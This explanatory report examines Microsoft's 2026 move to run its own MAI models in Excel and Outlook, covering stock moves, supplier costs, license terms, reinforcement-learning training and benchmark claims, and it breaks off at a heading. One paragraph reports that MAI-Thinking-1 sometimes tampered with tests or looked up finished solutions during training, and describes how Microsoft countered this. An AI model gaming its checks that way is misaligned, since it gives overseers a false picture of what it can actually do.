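Explaining the rise in Microsoft's shares as a coincidence requires fewer assumptions. On July 7, investors were moving money from chip stocks into other parts of the market, including software. Reuters quoted Zachary Hill, a fund manager at Horizon Investments, who called the day's story "rotation" and said it had been going on for weeks. Tsilis wrote in *Closing Bell*, a market report for Schwab Network, that investors were moving into defensive shares and "oversold tech names," meaning technology companies whose shares had fallen further than seemed justified. Microsoft fitted that description. A week later,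 the broker XTB (2026) reported that Microsoft's shares were down about 20% for the year, among the worst results of the largest technology companies. None of the market reports from Reuters, Barchart and Schwab Network mentioned Microsoft or its AI models as a reason for the day's moves.

Microsoft was also in the news for other reasons. Around July 6, Morningstar's *Software stocks have rarely seen such divergent performances* included Microsoft among an analyst's five favorite software shares for the second half of the year, though the analyst did not expect much momentum until after the summer's earnings reports. For the same week, Lincoln listed thousands of job cuts, a restructuring of the Xbox games business and a class-action lawsuit by investors over what Microsoft had disclosed about Copilot and its Azure cloud service. On July 6, the research firm Wolfe lowered its target price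 for the shares from $570 to $525, although it still expected them to beat the market. An event study on daily prices can't separate the effects of this news from the effect of Bloomberg's report, because it measures only the combined effect of each day's news.

The fall in Microsoft's shares on July 8 also fits somewhat better with the earlier rise being a coincidence. If investors had decided that Microsoft's future costs would be lower, they had no obvious reason to change their minds overnight. Technology shares generally rose that day, so a weak market does not easily explain the drop. But later, unrelated news could have pushed the shares down, and trading in Microsoft was 35% below its average volume.

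A more basic problem is that Bloomberg's report may have come out after the shares rose. SiliconANGLE had an article about it online by 7:54 p.m. New York time on July 7, nearly four hours after the stock market closed, so Bloomberg published before then, but this doesn't show how long before. If the report came out after 4 p.m., it cannot have caused the rise during that day's regular trading, and July 8, when the shares fell, would be the day to study.

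The rise in software shares better explains most of the gain, although Bloomberg's report may have added a little. Minute-by-minute prices would test this much better than daily closes. If Microsoft's shares jumped just after the headline appeared while other software companies' shares stayed flat, that would be good evidence that the report had an effect. The report could not have caused a gain that came before the headline.

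## Why did Microsoft want to rely less on OpenAI and Anthropic?

Cost is the best-documented reason, but it applied differently to the two suppliers. Microsoft paid Anthropic for its models, so moving prompts away from Claude could save money. Microsoft could run OpenAI's models at no extra charge under rights that last through 2032, so it mostly needed to have an alternative ready before those rights expire. Microsoft's executives also wanted to protect profit margins and avoid depending on a model they could lose.

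### What Microsoft pays Anthropic

Suleyman told Bloomberg that he wanted to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" what Microsoft pays Anthropic. In the same interview, he called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and said he thought many people were urgently looking for alternatives, The Next Web reported. He was speaking in June, during the week of the Build conference, and was promoting Microsoft AI's new models mainly on price. He claimed, for example, that a Microsoft model refined for the consulting firm McKinsey had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with ten times the cost efficiency. His remarks were partly a sales pitch, but Microsoft's payments to Anthropic were in fact growing.

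Suleyman didn't say how large the bill was, and the published estimates all come from The Information. In January 2026, *Microsoft’s Spending on Anthropic AI Is on Pace to Hit $500 Million*, by Holmes, Muppidi and Perloff, put it at nearly $500 million a year for AI in Microsoft's products, citing one person with direct knowledge. By October, Microsoft was on track to pay more than $2 billion a year for Copilot, according to Parekh's summary of Holmes's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. The bill seems to have roughly quadrupled in nine months, though the two figures may not cover the same products.

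Microsoft was also paying for its own employees to use Anthropic's technology, which executives projected early in 2026 would cost at least $1 billion a year, according to Sina Finance's *微软将内部Claude 使用支出削减三分之一* (2026). Microsoft then told staff to use Claude less and its own tools more, and cut the budget by over a third. In the cloud and AI division, which has more than 60,000 employees, each person could previously use up to $100,000 worth of AI models a month. The division recently cut the limit to about $10,000 for most purposes, and some engineers complained. These cuts support Suleyman's account better than his interview does, because Microsoft accepted some discontent among its engineers to save the money.

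Eliminating a $2 billion bill would add nearly all of the $2.2 billion in yearly profit needed to justify the July 7 rise in Microsoft's market value. But Microsoft would still have to pay to run whatever replaced Claude, and its own models are only one possible replacement. Charles Lamanna, who was running Office and Copilot by October, made Copilot's agent mode rely more on OpenAI's models as they caught up with Anthropic's during 2026, because Microsoft could run those models for free. For difficult work in Excel, the cheapest substitute for Claude was often another supplier's model.

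### The OpenAI license and its end date

Bloomberg wrote that "the clock is ticking" on Microsoft's discount for OpenAI's technology. The contract in force that July dated from April 27, 2026, when Microsoft announced it in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (2026). OpenAI published the same terms in *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*.

| Subject | Terms in July 2026 | End date |
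|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Non-exclusive | Through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue, up to a total cap | Through 2030 |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | No more revenue share | Ended with the amendment |
| Cloud services | Azure is the primary cloud, but OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud | None announced |

OpenAI's revenue share is 20%, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The companies did not disclose the cap on that share, but a figure of $38 billion appears in the title of an aggregator's summary, Particle News' *OpenAI-Microsoft deal caps revenue share at $38 billion*.

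No discount appears in the published terms. Bloomberg probably meant the license, which lets Microsoft run OpenAI's models in its own data centers. Microsoft then pays for the chips and electricity but doesn't pay the price OpenAI charges other customers. The Next Web found that Microsoft had no similar arrangement with Anthropic.

If Microsoft and OpenAI do not renew the license, Microsoft could have to pay market prices from 2033, or do without OpenAI's newest models. Microsoft still had more than six years to prepare when Bloomberg's report appeared, but it had started late. Its earlier contract with OpenAI prohibited it from training models above a certain size, Suleyman told Kahn (2026) in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*, and that limit was removed only when the contract was renegotiated in late 2025. In May 2026 Suleyman expected to need another two to three years to catch up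 with the top laboratories, and he wanted Microsoft to be self-sufficient before 2030. On that schedule, its own models would be ready about three years before the license ends.

The April amendment also removed uncertainty about OpenAI's revenue-share payments, which had depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that this condition was gone, because the payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Because the terms now had fixed dates and Microsoft no longer owed a revenue share, Microsoft had less immediate reason to leave OpenAI in July than a year earlier.

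Microsoft has to pay for the computing that runs a model even when the license is free. On its July 29 earnings call, the company said that demand for Azure still exceeded the capacity it could supply. A chip answering Copilot prompts can't be rented to an Azure customer at the same time. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that when Microsoft got more out of its existing machines, it was able to sell the extra capacity within the same quarter. A smaller model that needs less computing could therefore earn Microsoft money even where it replaced an OpenAI model that was free to license.

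### A fixed price and rising use

Copilot's standard price is $30 per user per month, however many prompts the user sends. The cost of answering them rises with every prompt:

monthly profit per seat = $30 − (number of prompts × cost per prompt)

At the previous section's middle estimate of 10 cents a prompt, someone who sends 25 prompts a week uses about $10.83 worth of AI a month, leaving $19.17 before Microsoft's other expenses. At 50 prompts a week, the AI costs $21.67 and $8.33 remains. At about 69 a week, or 14 per working day, nothing is left. Traditional Office subscriptions have much less of this problem because each additional use of Excel costs Microsoft very little.

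Copilot use was rising quickly, with conversations per user nearly doubling. On the call, Microsoft reported that gross margin in the division that includes Office "decreased slightly with increased M365 Copilot usage." Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service. The decline is good evidence of a cost problem, but not of a severe one. The division's gross profit still grew 14%, as fast as its revenue. Its results also include LinkedIn and Dynamics, Microsoft's business management software, so they don't measure Copilot alone. Engineering improvements had also helped, and Microsoft said its systems could process four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year.

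Sending some prompts to a cheaper model lowers the average cost, which is easy to calculate:

average cost = (cheap share × cheap cost) + (remaining share × expensive cost)

The expensive model's assumed cost of 10 cents a prompt is not far from list prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those rates, a prompt would cost 12.5 cents if the model read 19,000 tokens and wrote 1,000. The same prompt would cost 24 cents with Anthropic's Fable 5, which was listed at $10 and $50. The table assumes that the cheap model costs 1 cent a prompt, a tenth as much as the expensive one. That ratio matches Suleyman's claim about the McKinsey model, so it may overstate the savings. The last column assumes 25 prompts a week.

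| Share sent to the cheap model | Calculation, in cents | Average cost per prompt | Saving | AI cost per seat per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10 | 9.91 cents | 0.9% | $10.74 |
| 50% | 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 10 | 5.5 cents | 45% | $5.96 |
| 90% | 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 10 | 1.9 cents | 81% | $2.06 |

The MAI share in the first row is probably larger than the models' actual share across Copilot in July, and it saves about 9 cents per seat per month. The last row uses the split Microsoft has described for its cybersecurity software, in which a small model handles up to 90% of tasks and a much larger one handles the rest. At that share, even 50 prompts a week would cost only $4.12 a month.

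The formula exaggerates the saving if the prompts that stay with the expensive model are also the longest. If the hardest 10% of prompts had accounted for half of the original cost, moving the other 90% to a model at a tenth of the price would reduce the average to 5.5 cents, not 1.9. Failed attempts also add to the cost. If the expensive model had to redo one in ten of the cheap model's answers in the table's last row, the average would rise from 1.9 to 2.8 cents.

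Hood listed "model diversification" among the ways Microsoft could improve its margins, alongside better chips and more efficient data centers. Microsoft was also starting to charge for some products by usage. It did so in June for GitHub Copilot, and in July for Copilot Cowork, a tool that carries out longer tasks across the Office programs. Hood said GitHub Copilot's effect on margins improved as the quarter went on. Kahn described the general direction as a license that includes an allowance of tokens, with extra charges beyond it. Customers would then pay for at least some of the heavy use, so Microsoft could protect its margins without replacing any models. A cheaper model would still increase its profit on each prompt.

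### Protection against losing a model

On the July 29 call, Satya Nadella argued that Microsoft's approach was "not just about cost" but also helped keep a business running, "because every model is substitutable." Swapping models depends on keeping a product's harness separate from any one family of models. The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, context and tools and carries out its actions. Nadella also warned companies not to be at the mercy of one model's refusals, and said they would need to keep working if a model went away.

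Suleyman (2026) published the same argument that day in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*. He wrote that every business must assume that any model it depends on could disappear because of a security incident, a disagreement over business or policy, or a geopolitical shift.

Microsoft had already come close to such a loss. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Nadella only minutes before announcing it. Altman returned within five days, but people familiar with Nadella's thinking told Kahn that the crisis had left him shaken and looking for a hedge. Four months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and his staff from Inflection in a $650 million deal. A more recent example involved Anthropic. In June 2026, the consultancy Columbus listed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as "still offline" in *Microsoft and Anthropic are now competitors*.

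The history makes resilience a believable motive, and that history began before the complaints about Anthropic's prices. But Nadella and Suleyman made their case three weeks after Bloomberg's report, while promoting a system that Microsoft sells to other companies. Copilot already had some protection because it could switch between OpenAI and Anthropic if one failed. A small Microsoft model can take over only the tasks it does well, so it would be a poor substitute for Claude Opus on difficult financial modeling.

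Microsoft's own models could also help it bargain over price, because it would have an alternative to its suppliers. The Decoder's *Despite OpenAI partnership, Microsoft is one of Anthropic's biggest customers* suggested that Microsoft had bought from Anthropic partly to gain leverage over OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had also become Microsoft's competitors. Since January 2026, Anthropic had offered Claude Cowork, which can operate Excel and PowerPoint by itself, and in February OpenAI launched a platform for companies to build and manage AI agents.

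### Microsoft's reasons to keep its suppliers

Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, a stake that Particle News estimated at $228 billion based on OpenAI's valuation in February 2026. Microsoft also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and it reported a $3.2 billion gain on that investment for April to June 2026. That gain is more than Microsoft was on track to pay Anthropic for Copilot in a year, although it is a rise in the investment's value and not cash Microsoft can use to pay Anthropic.

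Both companies are also major Azure customers. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on the service. Anthropic committed $30 billion when the partnership began. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that by November 2026 this commitment was at least $44.9 billion through June 2033. Spread evenly, that is about $6.7 billion a year, more than three times the estimated Copilot bill. These figures are hard to reconcile with Columbus's claim in June that the partnership "functionally ended" when Microsoft brought out its own model for Cowork.

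Microsoft told investors that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue for the year to June came from customers other than frontier model companies. The rest, more than $21 billion, came from frontier model companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI matters even more to future sales. Business customers' contracts that Microsoft had not yet counted as revenue grew 84% in value over the year, but only 25% without OpenAI.

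Microsoft would put little of this money at risk by replacing some of the suppliers' models in Office. Anthropic owes its minimum payment whether or not it uses the computing capacity, and can cancel only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $17 billion. At that pace, losing all $2 billion of Microsoft's Copilot spending would reduce its annual sales by about 3%. Microsoft's investments and cloud contracts give it strong reasons to stay on good terms with both companies, but less reason to use their models for every spreadsheet prompt.

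Customers' preferences are harder for Microsoft to work around. Kahn reported that many businesses preferred Claude for complex tasks and liked having the option to use it in Copilot. The number of Azure customers building software with models from more than one company had grown fivefold since January. Levi Strauss, for example, used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft has a direct interest in meeting this demand and counts sales of Anthropic's models toward its Azure salespeople's quotas, as it does sales of its own software. Nadella told investors that companies should use frontier models for what they do best and cheaper ones for the rest.

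## How can a smaller model do the same work, and how well does it do it?

A small model can match a much larger one on a narrow range of tasks if its developers train it heavily on those tasks. On July 23, 2026, sixteen days after Bloomberg's report, Microsoft AI said it had done this for Excel by taking a checkpoint, or saved version, of its coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash and training it further on spreadsheet work. Microsoft says the result is as good as a leading OpenAI model on common tasks, but it has published very little evidence for that.

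### Training a coding model on spreadsheets

MAI-Code-1-Flash could already work through a task in several steps. According to Microsoft AI's model card, its training included about 2 million artificial tasks, arranged from simple to complex, followed by reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task in a simulated workplace (the environment), a grader scores the attempt, and software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.

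For Excel, Microsoft AI published a short description and a flowchart of the loop. One round would go roughly like this:

1. The environment gives the model a workbook and a request, such as "Total the sales by region."
2. The model chooses an action using its spreadsheet tools, such as reading some cells or writing a formula. The environment carries out the action and returns the result, which might be new values or an error message. The model then chooses its next action, and continues until it considers the task finished.
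3. A grader scores the outcome.
4. The training software changes the model's weights (another word for its parameters) to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

Microsoft calls the whole process hill-climbing because it repeats the loop until the model reaches a target on the product's own tests. It has not published the tools, tasks, grading rules or exact algorithm it used for Excel. The best available guide is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the division's larger model. Microsoft AI trained that model with a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task.

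### A worked example

Suppose a sheet has four sales: North 120, South 80, North 30 and South 90. The correct totals are 150 for North and 170 for South. The model attempts the task four times, and the grader gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt was than the others:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

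Here the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Attempt | What the model does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a formula that adds up each region's sales | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Builds a pivot table, Excel's tool for summarizing data | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Writes a formula that misses the last row, so South comes to 80 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Puts the overall total, 320, beside both regions | 0 | −1 |

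The software makes every token in the first two attempts slightly more likely and every token in the last two slightly less likely. This is crude, because attempt 3 may have begun well by reading the right table. But if all four attempts began that way, the increases and decreases roughly cancel out, so the software mainly changes the likelihood of the steps that differed.

If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each of the three failures −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four had been correct, their scores would not have differed and the model would have had nothing to learn. To avoid wasting effort on such cases, Microsoft AI discarded tasks that MAI-Thinking-1 got right less than 10% or more than 80% of the time. It normally used 128 attempts per task, not four, and limited how far one round of updates could raise the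 probability of any token. Training took thousands of steps.

According to the same report, Microsoft also trained MAI-Thinking-1 to keep its answers short. For much of the training, it lowered the scores of long answers, with a larger penalty on easy tasks. Suppose attempts 1 and 2, the two correct ones, used 10% and 50% of the maximum length, and the two failures did too. With Microsoft's published settings, the advantages of the correct attempts would become about +1.05 and +0.95. Both would still become more likely, but the shorter one would gain more. If Microsoft did something similar for Excel, the savings would come from writing fewer tokens as well as from using less computing for each one.

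The grader has to be hard to fool. A fifth attempt might type 150 and 170 into the cells as plain numbers. A grader that checked only the totals would reward it, even though the totals would be wrong as soon as somebody changed a sale. A better grader could change one of the sales and check whether the total updated. Microsoft had a similar problem with MAI-Thinking-1, which sometimes searched a software project's history for the finished solution or tampered with the tests. Microsoft AI removed the later history, restored the test files before grading and had another AI model look for cheating. It hasn't described similar precautions for Excel.

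### Why coding skill might carry over

Excel is more like a programming tool than it looks. Mukul Singh, who leads the science team behind the Office agents, called it a "low-resource" programming language in *How Excel got agentic*, an interview in Microsoft's publication Command Line. The term means that AI models have few examples of the language to learn from. When someone clicks the button to create a pivot table, Excel runs about five to ten lines of code. A model can write that code itself, and it can control nearly everything else in Excel this way.

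The working method is also similar to programming, where a programmer changes some code, runs it, reads the error and tries again. Singh said OpenAI's earlier models failed after a couple of actions in Excel, but o1, its first reasoning model, tried to recover. For example, when Excel returned an error because the place o1 had chosen for a pivot table already contained data, o1 looked for a way around the problem. MAI-Code-1-Flash had practiced this kind of recovery on software projects, so the Excel training could concentrate on Excel's tools and conventions.

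Skills sometimes seem to transfer between tasks like these. When Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on a mixture of tasks, the science and mathematics training also improved its programming and tool use, but the programming and tool-use training didn't affect its science and mathematics. Microsoft hasn't published a comparison between its Excel model and one that had the same spreadsheet training without the earlier coding training, so it is unclear how much the coding helped.

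Some spreadsheet work has little to do with code. The original MAI-Code-1-Flash accepts only text, according to Microsoft AI. Unless Microsoft added image input for Excel, the model could set up a chart but could not view it to check for overlapping labels. The model card also lists English as the only supported language, while people use Excel in many languages. Microsoft has not said whether the extra training changed this.

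### Replacing one model with another

The software around a model, called the harness, sends it the user's request, the relevant part of the workbook and a list of available tools. The model returns an instruction, such as to write a certain formula in cell E2, and the harness carries it out in Excel. Another model can take over if it accepts the same information and returns instructions in the same form. Microsoft says it keeps the harness, context, memory and "action space" (the set of things a model can do) independent of any one supplier's models.

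This makes models replaceable, but not equally good. Xu (2026), in *MAI-Code-1-Flash*, explains that training a model for the harness in Visual Studio Code can improve its quality and efficiency. The Excel model has presumably gained a similar advantage from training with Excel's tools. Microsoft could replace it with a general model from OpenAI or Anthropic without rebuilding the harness, but the new model might need different instructions to perform as well as it can. The harness can also make a small model's task easier, for example by representing a spreadsheet concisely. Singh said that his team had written three papers on that problem alone.

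Microsoft hasn't explained how it decides which Excel prompts go to the MAI model. It could use any of several methods:

- Fixed rules could send certain tasks, such as writing a single formula, to the small model.
- A classifier, a small program that estimates how hard each request is, could choose between the models.
- The small model could try first, with a larger one taking over if a check failed.
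- Microsoft could send a random share of prompts to the small model as a trial.

The cybersecurity software that Suleyman described is a precedent for routing tasks by difficulty. An October illustration by Parekh, a commentator, shows a router sending tasks from Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook to OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft models. It shows the general arrangement but not the rules the router follows.

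The phrase "most common tasks" in Microsoft's quality claims would fit a system that sends routine work to the small model, but it could also just describe the tasks Microsoft used to compare the models.

### Why older chips lower the cost

Microsoft AI can run the Excel model on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, released in 2020 and 2022, as well as on the newest ones. The main reason is probably memory. MAI-Code-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters, which take up 274 gigabytes in a common format that uses two bytes for each. An A100 or H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so four can hold the model and leave some room for the text it is processing. MAI-Thinking-1, with about 1 trillion parameters, would need 25 chips in the same format, or more than three standard eight-chip servers.

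Developers can also shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. An October update in Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) describes a version of the coding model's successor that uses three bits per parameter and gets comparable results on two programming tests. Its parameters would take up about 52 gigabytes and fit on one chip. Microsoft has not disclosed which storage format it uses in Excel.

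Microsoft already owns many A100s and H100s, so using them for Copilot leaves more of the newest chips for large models and Azure customers. Older chips process fewer tokens per second and use more electricity per token, which can offset the savings, but a small model compensates by needing less calculation per token. Microsoft says the older chips significantly lower its costs, but it has not given a figure for Excel.

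### What Microsoft claimed in June

At Build on June 2, Microsoft AI said its tuned Excel model was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 "on public and private benchmarks" and up to ten times more efficient. It did not name the benchmarks or publish any scores. Developers can use private benchmarks as training targets, which makes a good score weaker evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar requests.

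According to a footnote, the tenfold efficiency improvement is a projection of how many more output tokens a dollar buys. It doesn't measure the cost of completing an Excel task. Microsoft calculated it from OpenAI's public prices and from MAI prices that it adjusted for model size. But Microsoft doesn't pay OpenAI's public prices for Copilot, so its own saving could be much smaller.

Output tokens are also only part of the bill. At the GPT-5.5 prices given earlier, a request with 19,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 9.5 cents for input and 3 cents for output. Making only the output ten times cheaper would reduce the total from 12.5 cents to 9.8, a saving of about 22%. A small model would almost certainly have cheaper input too, though the footnote does not cover this, so the real saving at list prices should be larger.

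### What Microsoft claimed in July

By July 23, Microsoft AI was citing user feedback from the live product as evidence that the MAI model was "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks." Nadella and Suleyman repeated the claim on July 29 without adding evidence. The earlier comparison with GPT-5.4 was based on benchmarks rather than user feedback, so the two claims can't show how much the model improved.

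Feedback from real work has an advantage over benchmarks, because it covers the requests people actually make. Even so, Microsoft left out almost everything needed to judge it:

- It did not list the "most common tasks" or say what share of Excel prompts they make up.
- It did not say how many people gave feedback, or whether they clicked a rating button, kept the model's changes or answered a survey.
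- It gave no satisfaction scores or error rates for either model.
- It gave no results for difficult tasks.

The same post was more specific about GitHub Copilot, reporting for example that developers accepted code from MAI-Code-1-Flash about 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, which are also small models. But for Excel, Microsoft claimed that a model the same size as MAI-Code-1-Flash matched a much more powerful one. That is believable for simple requests, because two models that both nearly always add up a column correctly will look equal even if one can do much more.

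The post's one chart of training progress shows the pass rate rising from below 72% to 86%. Its points are labeled "Code" and "Excel," but its text description gives the test as SWE Bench, which consists of programming problems, so the 86% may not be a score for spreadsheet work.

The sample may have been small. Suppose Microsoft had 1,000 ratings for each model and users approved of about 85% of the answers. The usual margin of error for the difference between the two approval rates would be about 3 percentage points. If the ratings covered ten kinds of task, with 100 per model for each, the margin for any one task would be about 10 points. Models rated "on par" could then differ on some tasks by enough for users to notice.

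Routing could also distort the comparison. A model that is worse at both easy and hard prompts can still get better feedback overall if it receives more of the easy ones, as in the invented numbers below.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on easy prompts | 85% | 90% |
| Approval on hard prompts | 50% | 60% |
| Share of its prompts that are easy | 95% | 50% |
| Overall approval | 83% | 75% |

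Restricting the comparison to common tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some chart requests are harder than others. The best solution is to assign similar prompts to the two models at random. Microsoft may have done this, but it hasn't said so.

Users can also approve of inaccurate answers. In the worked example, attempt 3 produced a neat table in which South's total was 80 instead of 170, and a busy user might well approve of it. Feedback is more likely to reveal slow answers, ugly charts and obvious failures than to reveal a formula that misses the last row.

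An average also doesn't show whether a model is dependable. Command Line reported on ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system that tests AI agents by checking the records they leave behind instead of trusting their description of what they did. Across 18 models, the ranking by average success differed from the ranking by repeatable success. A model that gets a weekly report right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right, if each attempt is independent. At 98%, the chance is 82%. Finance staff who run the same report every week would care about that difference, but a satisfaction score might barely show it.

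### Independent tests

No outside tester appears to have published results for Microsoft's Excel model. Microsoft has described the model only as part of Excel, so a tester would have to test it through Copilot and know which prompts the model had answered.

Independent tests of other models show how much results depend on the difficulty of the task. Microsoft used the original version of SpreadsheetBench to test Agent Mode in 2025. A harder second version uses complex workbooks with several sheets. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.89% overall on the second version, with 62.5% on charts and other visualizations but only 12% on debugging, or finding and fixing errors in a workbook. GPT-5.2 scored 26.79% overall and 8% on debugging. A claim about "the most common tasks" could therefore be true of simple formulas and charts even if the same model failed at most repairs to a complicated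 workbook.

The best models have become much better at hard spreadsheet work since then. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build financial models in Excel. On October 20, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.67%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both within one percentage point. Each test took Fable 5.1 almost half an hour, cost $15.93 and used 4.58 million tokens, more than 200 times the 20,000 assumed earlier for an ordinary Copilot prompt. Microsoft has not claimed that its small model can do this kind of work.

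General rankings are less useful for judging a model that Microsoft trained for one program. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, for example, includes an index that combines office work with coding and science. A model could do badly on such an index and still be a good choice for simple Excel requests.

GPT-5.6 is also now an older model to compare against. By November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) was comparing the company's newest coding models with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Matching GPT-5.6 in July doesn't mean the Excel model would match the best alternatives at the end of the year, although the difference may not matter for adding up sales by region.

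### The model in Outlook

Much less is known about Outlook. Bloomberg's source said MAI models were already completing prompts in Outlook in early July. But Microsoft AI wrote on July 23 that it was "currently extending" its training approach to Outlook and other products, and Nadella did not mention an Outlook model on the earnings call six days later.

The two accounts can both be true. Microsoft may have been using a MAI model in Outlook that had no special training for email, since summarizing a thread is a common task for any language model. It may also have been testing an early version of an Outlook model on a small number of prompts. Or the source may have been wrong about Outlook. Microsoft has not identified the Outlook model or published any claim about its quality, so the Excel results shouldn't be taken as evidence of how well MAI models work in Outlook.

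Training a model for email is also different because a polite reply to a customer has no single correct wording, so a grader can't check it against a right answer as it can a sales total. For qualities like politeness, Microsoft AI used AI judges when it trained MAI-Thinking-1, and their opinions are less certain than a check of a sum. Mistakes in email can also be harder to undo, because a user can correct a formula but usually can't take back an email that somebody has read. Singh told Command Line that Outlook users like the agent to list what it proposes, such as sending a draft or deleting seven emails, so that they can accept or reject each item. Users can then catch a weaker model's mistakes before they do harm, but the list doesn't help when a summary leaves out an important message.

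## What has Microsoft confirmed since the report?

Microsoft has confirmed that one of its own models answers prompts in the live version of Excel. It has not confirmed Bloomberg's count of tens of thousands of prompts a week, and its statements about Outlook are inconsistent. The table compares Bloomberg's main claims with what was public by early December 2026.

| Bloomberg's claim | Status | Evidence |
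|---|---|---|
| MAI models answer prompts in Excel | Confirmed | Microsoft AI on July 23, Nadella on July 29 |
| MAI models answer prompts in Outlook | Partly supported | Accounts of a post by Nadella include Outlook, but Microsoft AI described that work as still under way |
| MAI models complete tens of thousands of prompts a week | Unconfirmed | Microsoft has published no count |
| Excel and Outlook had relied more heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic | Well supported for Excel, less so for Outlook | Microsoft's earlier announcements about its choice of models |
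| MAI models are a small share of overall AI usage | Unconfirmed but likely | Microsoft has published no share |
| Microsoft wants to reduce its AI costs | Confirmed | Earnings calls in April and July |
| MAI models are becoming competitive and cheaper | Claimed by Microsoft | Mostly its own tests and unpublished user feedback |
| GitHub Copilot uses a MAI model | Confirmed | 3 million users in one month, according to Nadella in October |
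| Teams will use a MAI transcription model | Planned, not confirmed as live | Earnings call in April, Suleyman in June |

On its April 29 earnings call, before Bloomberg's report, Microsoft told investors that it was developing its own models partly to "reduce COGS," or cost of goods sold, the direct cost of providing a product. By then, its image model was already working in Bing and PowerPoint, and the company was preparing its transcription model for Copilot and Teams.

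### Two posts on July 23

Nadella set out Microsoft's approach in a July 23 post called "Frontier Diffusion and Control." He argued that AI, unlike earlier software, costs a significant amount per use, so companies should look for the cheapest way to get a given result. ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’* quoted his advice to use "the right model for each task" and to improve the tools, context and harness around that model. Nadella cited Microsoft's own products as examples and reported "promising early results."

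Nadella made the claim in ITPro's headline, and added that the MAI models did this in many cases with "a fraction of the tokens." Microsoft AI claimed less in its own post that day. It called its Excel model "on par" with GPT-5.6, not better, and said its coding model used 10% fewer tokens than two small competitors in GitHub Copilot. Nadella may have had other products in mind, but these two examples don't support such a broad claim.

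In its post, Microsoft AI based the Excel claim on "production traffic," which normally means requests from people using the released product, so the model had gone beyond laboratory tests. Bloomberg had left that unclear, along with how long the model had been in use. It was probably live for at least a while before July 23, because Microsoft would have needed time to collect the feedback, but the company has not given a start date.

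The same post comes closest to confirming that MAI models took over work from other suppliers' models. It described models trained this way as capable of "tasks previously handled by larger, more expensive ones," but did not name the larger models. The comparison with GPT-5.6 doesn't identify them either, because Microsoft could have measured its model against OpenAI's even if Claude had been answering most of those prompts.

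According to State of AI's *Microsoft Is Reducing Its Dependence on Frontier Models* (2026), Nadella explicitly kept OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in Microsoft's system. He also proposed a test of independence: a product's evaluation results should keep improving even after its developers remove any one model. Microsoft therefore confirmed a change in the mix of models rather than a complete replacement, which is closer to Bloomberg's text than to its headline.

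Nadella was also promoting the tools Microsoft sells to other companies for training and combining models. State of AI pointed out that customers who follow this advice could end up depending on Microsoft's platform instead of a model supplier.

### Was Outlook already using a MAI model?

Accounts of Nadella's post differ from Microsoft AI's own post on the status of Outlook. ITPro reported that Microsoft had piloted MAI models in GitHub Copilot, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services, and planned to do the same with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint. State of AI described GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook as the "proof points," with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint next. But Microsoft AI listed Outlook with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint as products to which it was still extending its training method.

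The headline of Hindustan Times' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella shares MAI AI strategy* (2026) reported that the new models "will" power Copilot, Outlook and Excel. The future tense doesn't help settle the question, because a MAI model was already live in Excel.

ITPro and State of AI both summarized Nadella's list of products instead of quoting it, so his own wording may have been more cautious. Saying that a model is being piloted is also a weaker claim than saying it is generally available, because a company can limit a pilot to a few customers or its own employees. If Microsoft was piloting an unfinished Outlook model, both posts could be accurate.

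Microsoft has not clarified since the report whether MAI models were answering Outlook prompts. On July 29, Suleyman listed the products in which MAI models were already working, and Outlook was not among them. The picture at the top of his post included a mail icon next to those for Excel and PowerPoint, but an illustration is very weak evidence that a model is in use. Nadella's prepared remarks to investors in October did not mention MAI models in Outlook either. The Outlook claim is still plausible, but it depends on Bloomberg's anonymous source and on secondhand accounts of one post.

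### What Nadella told investors on July 29

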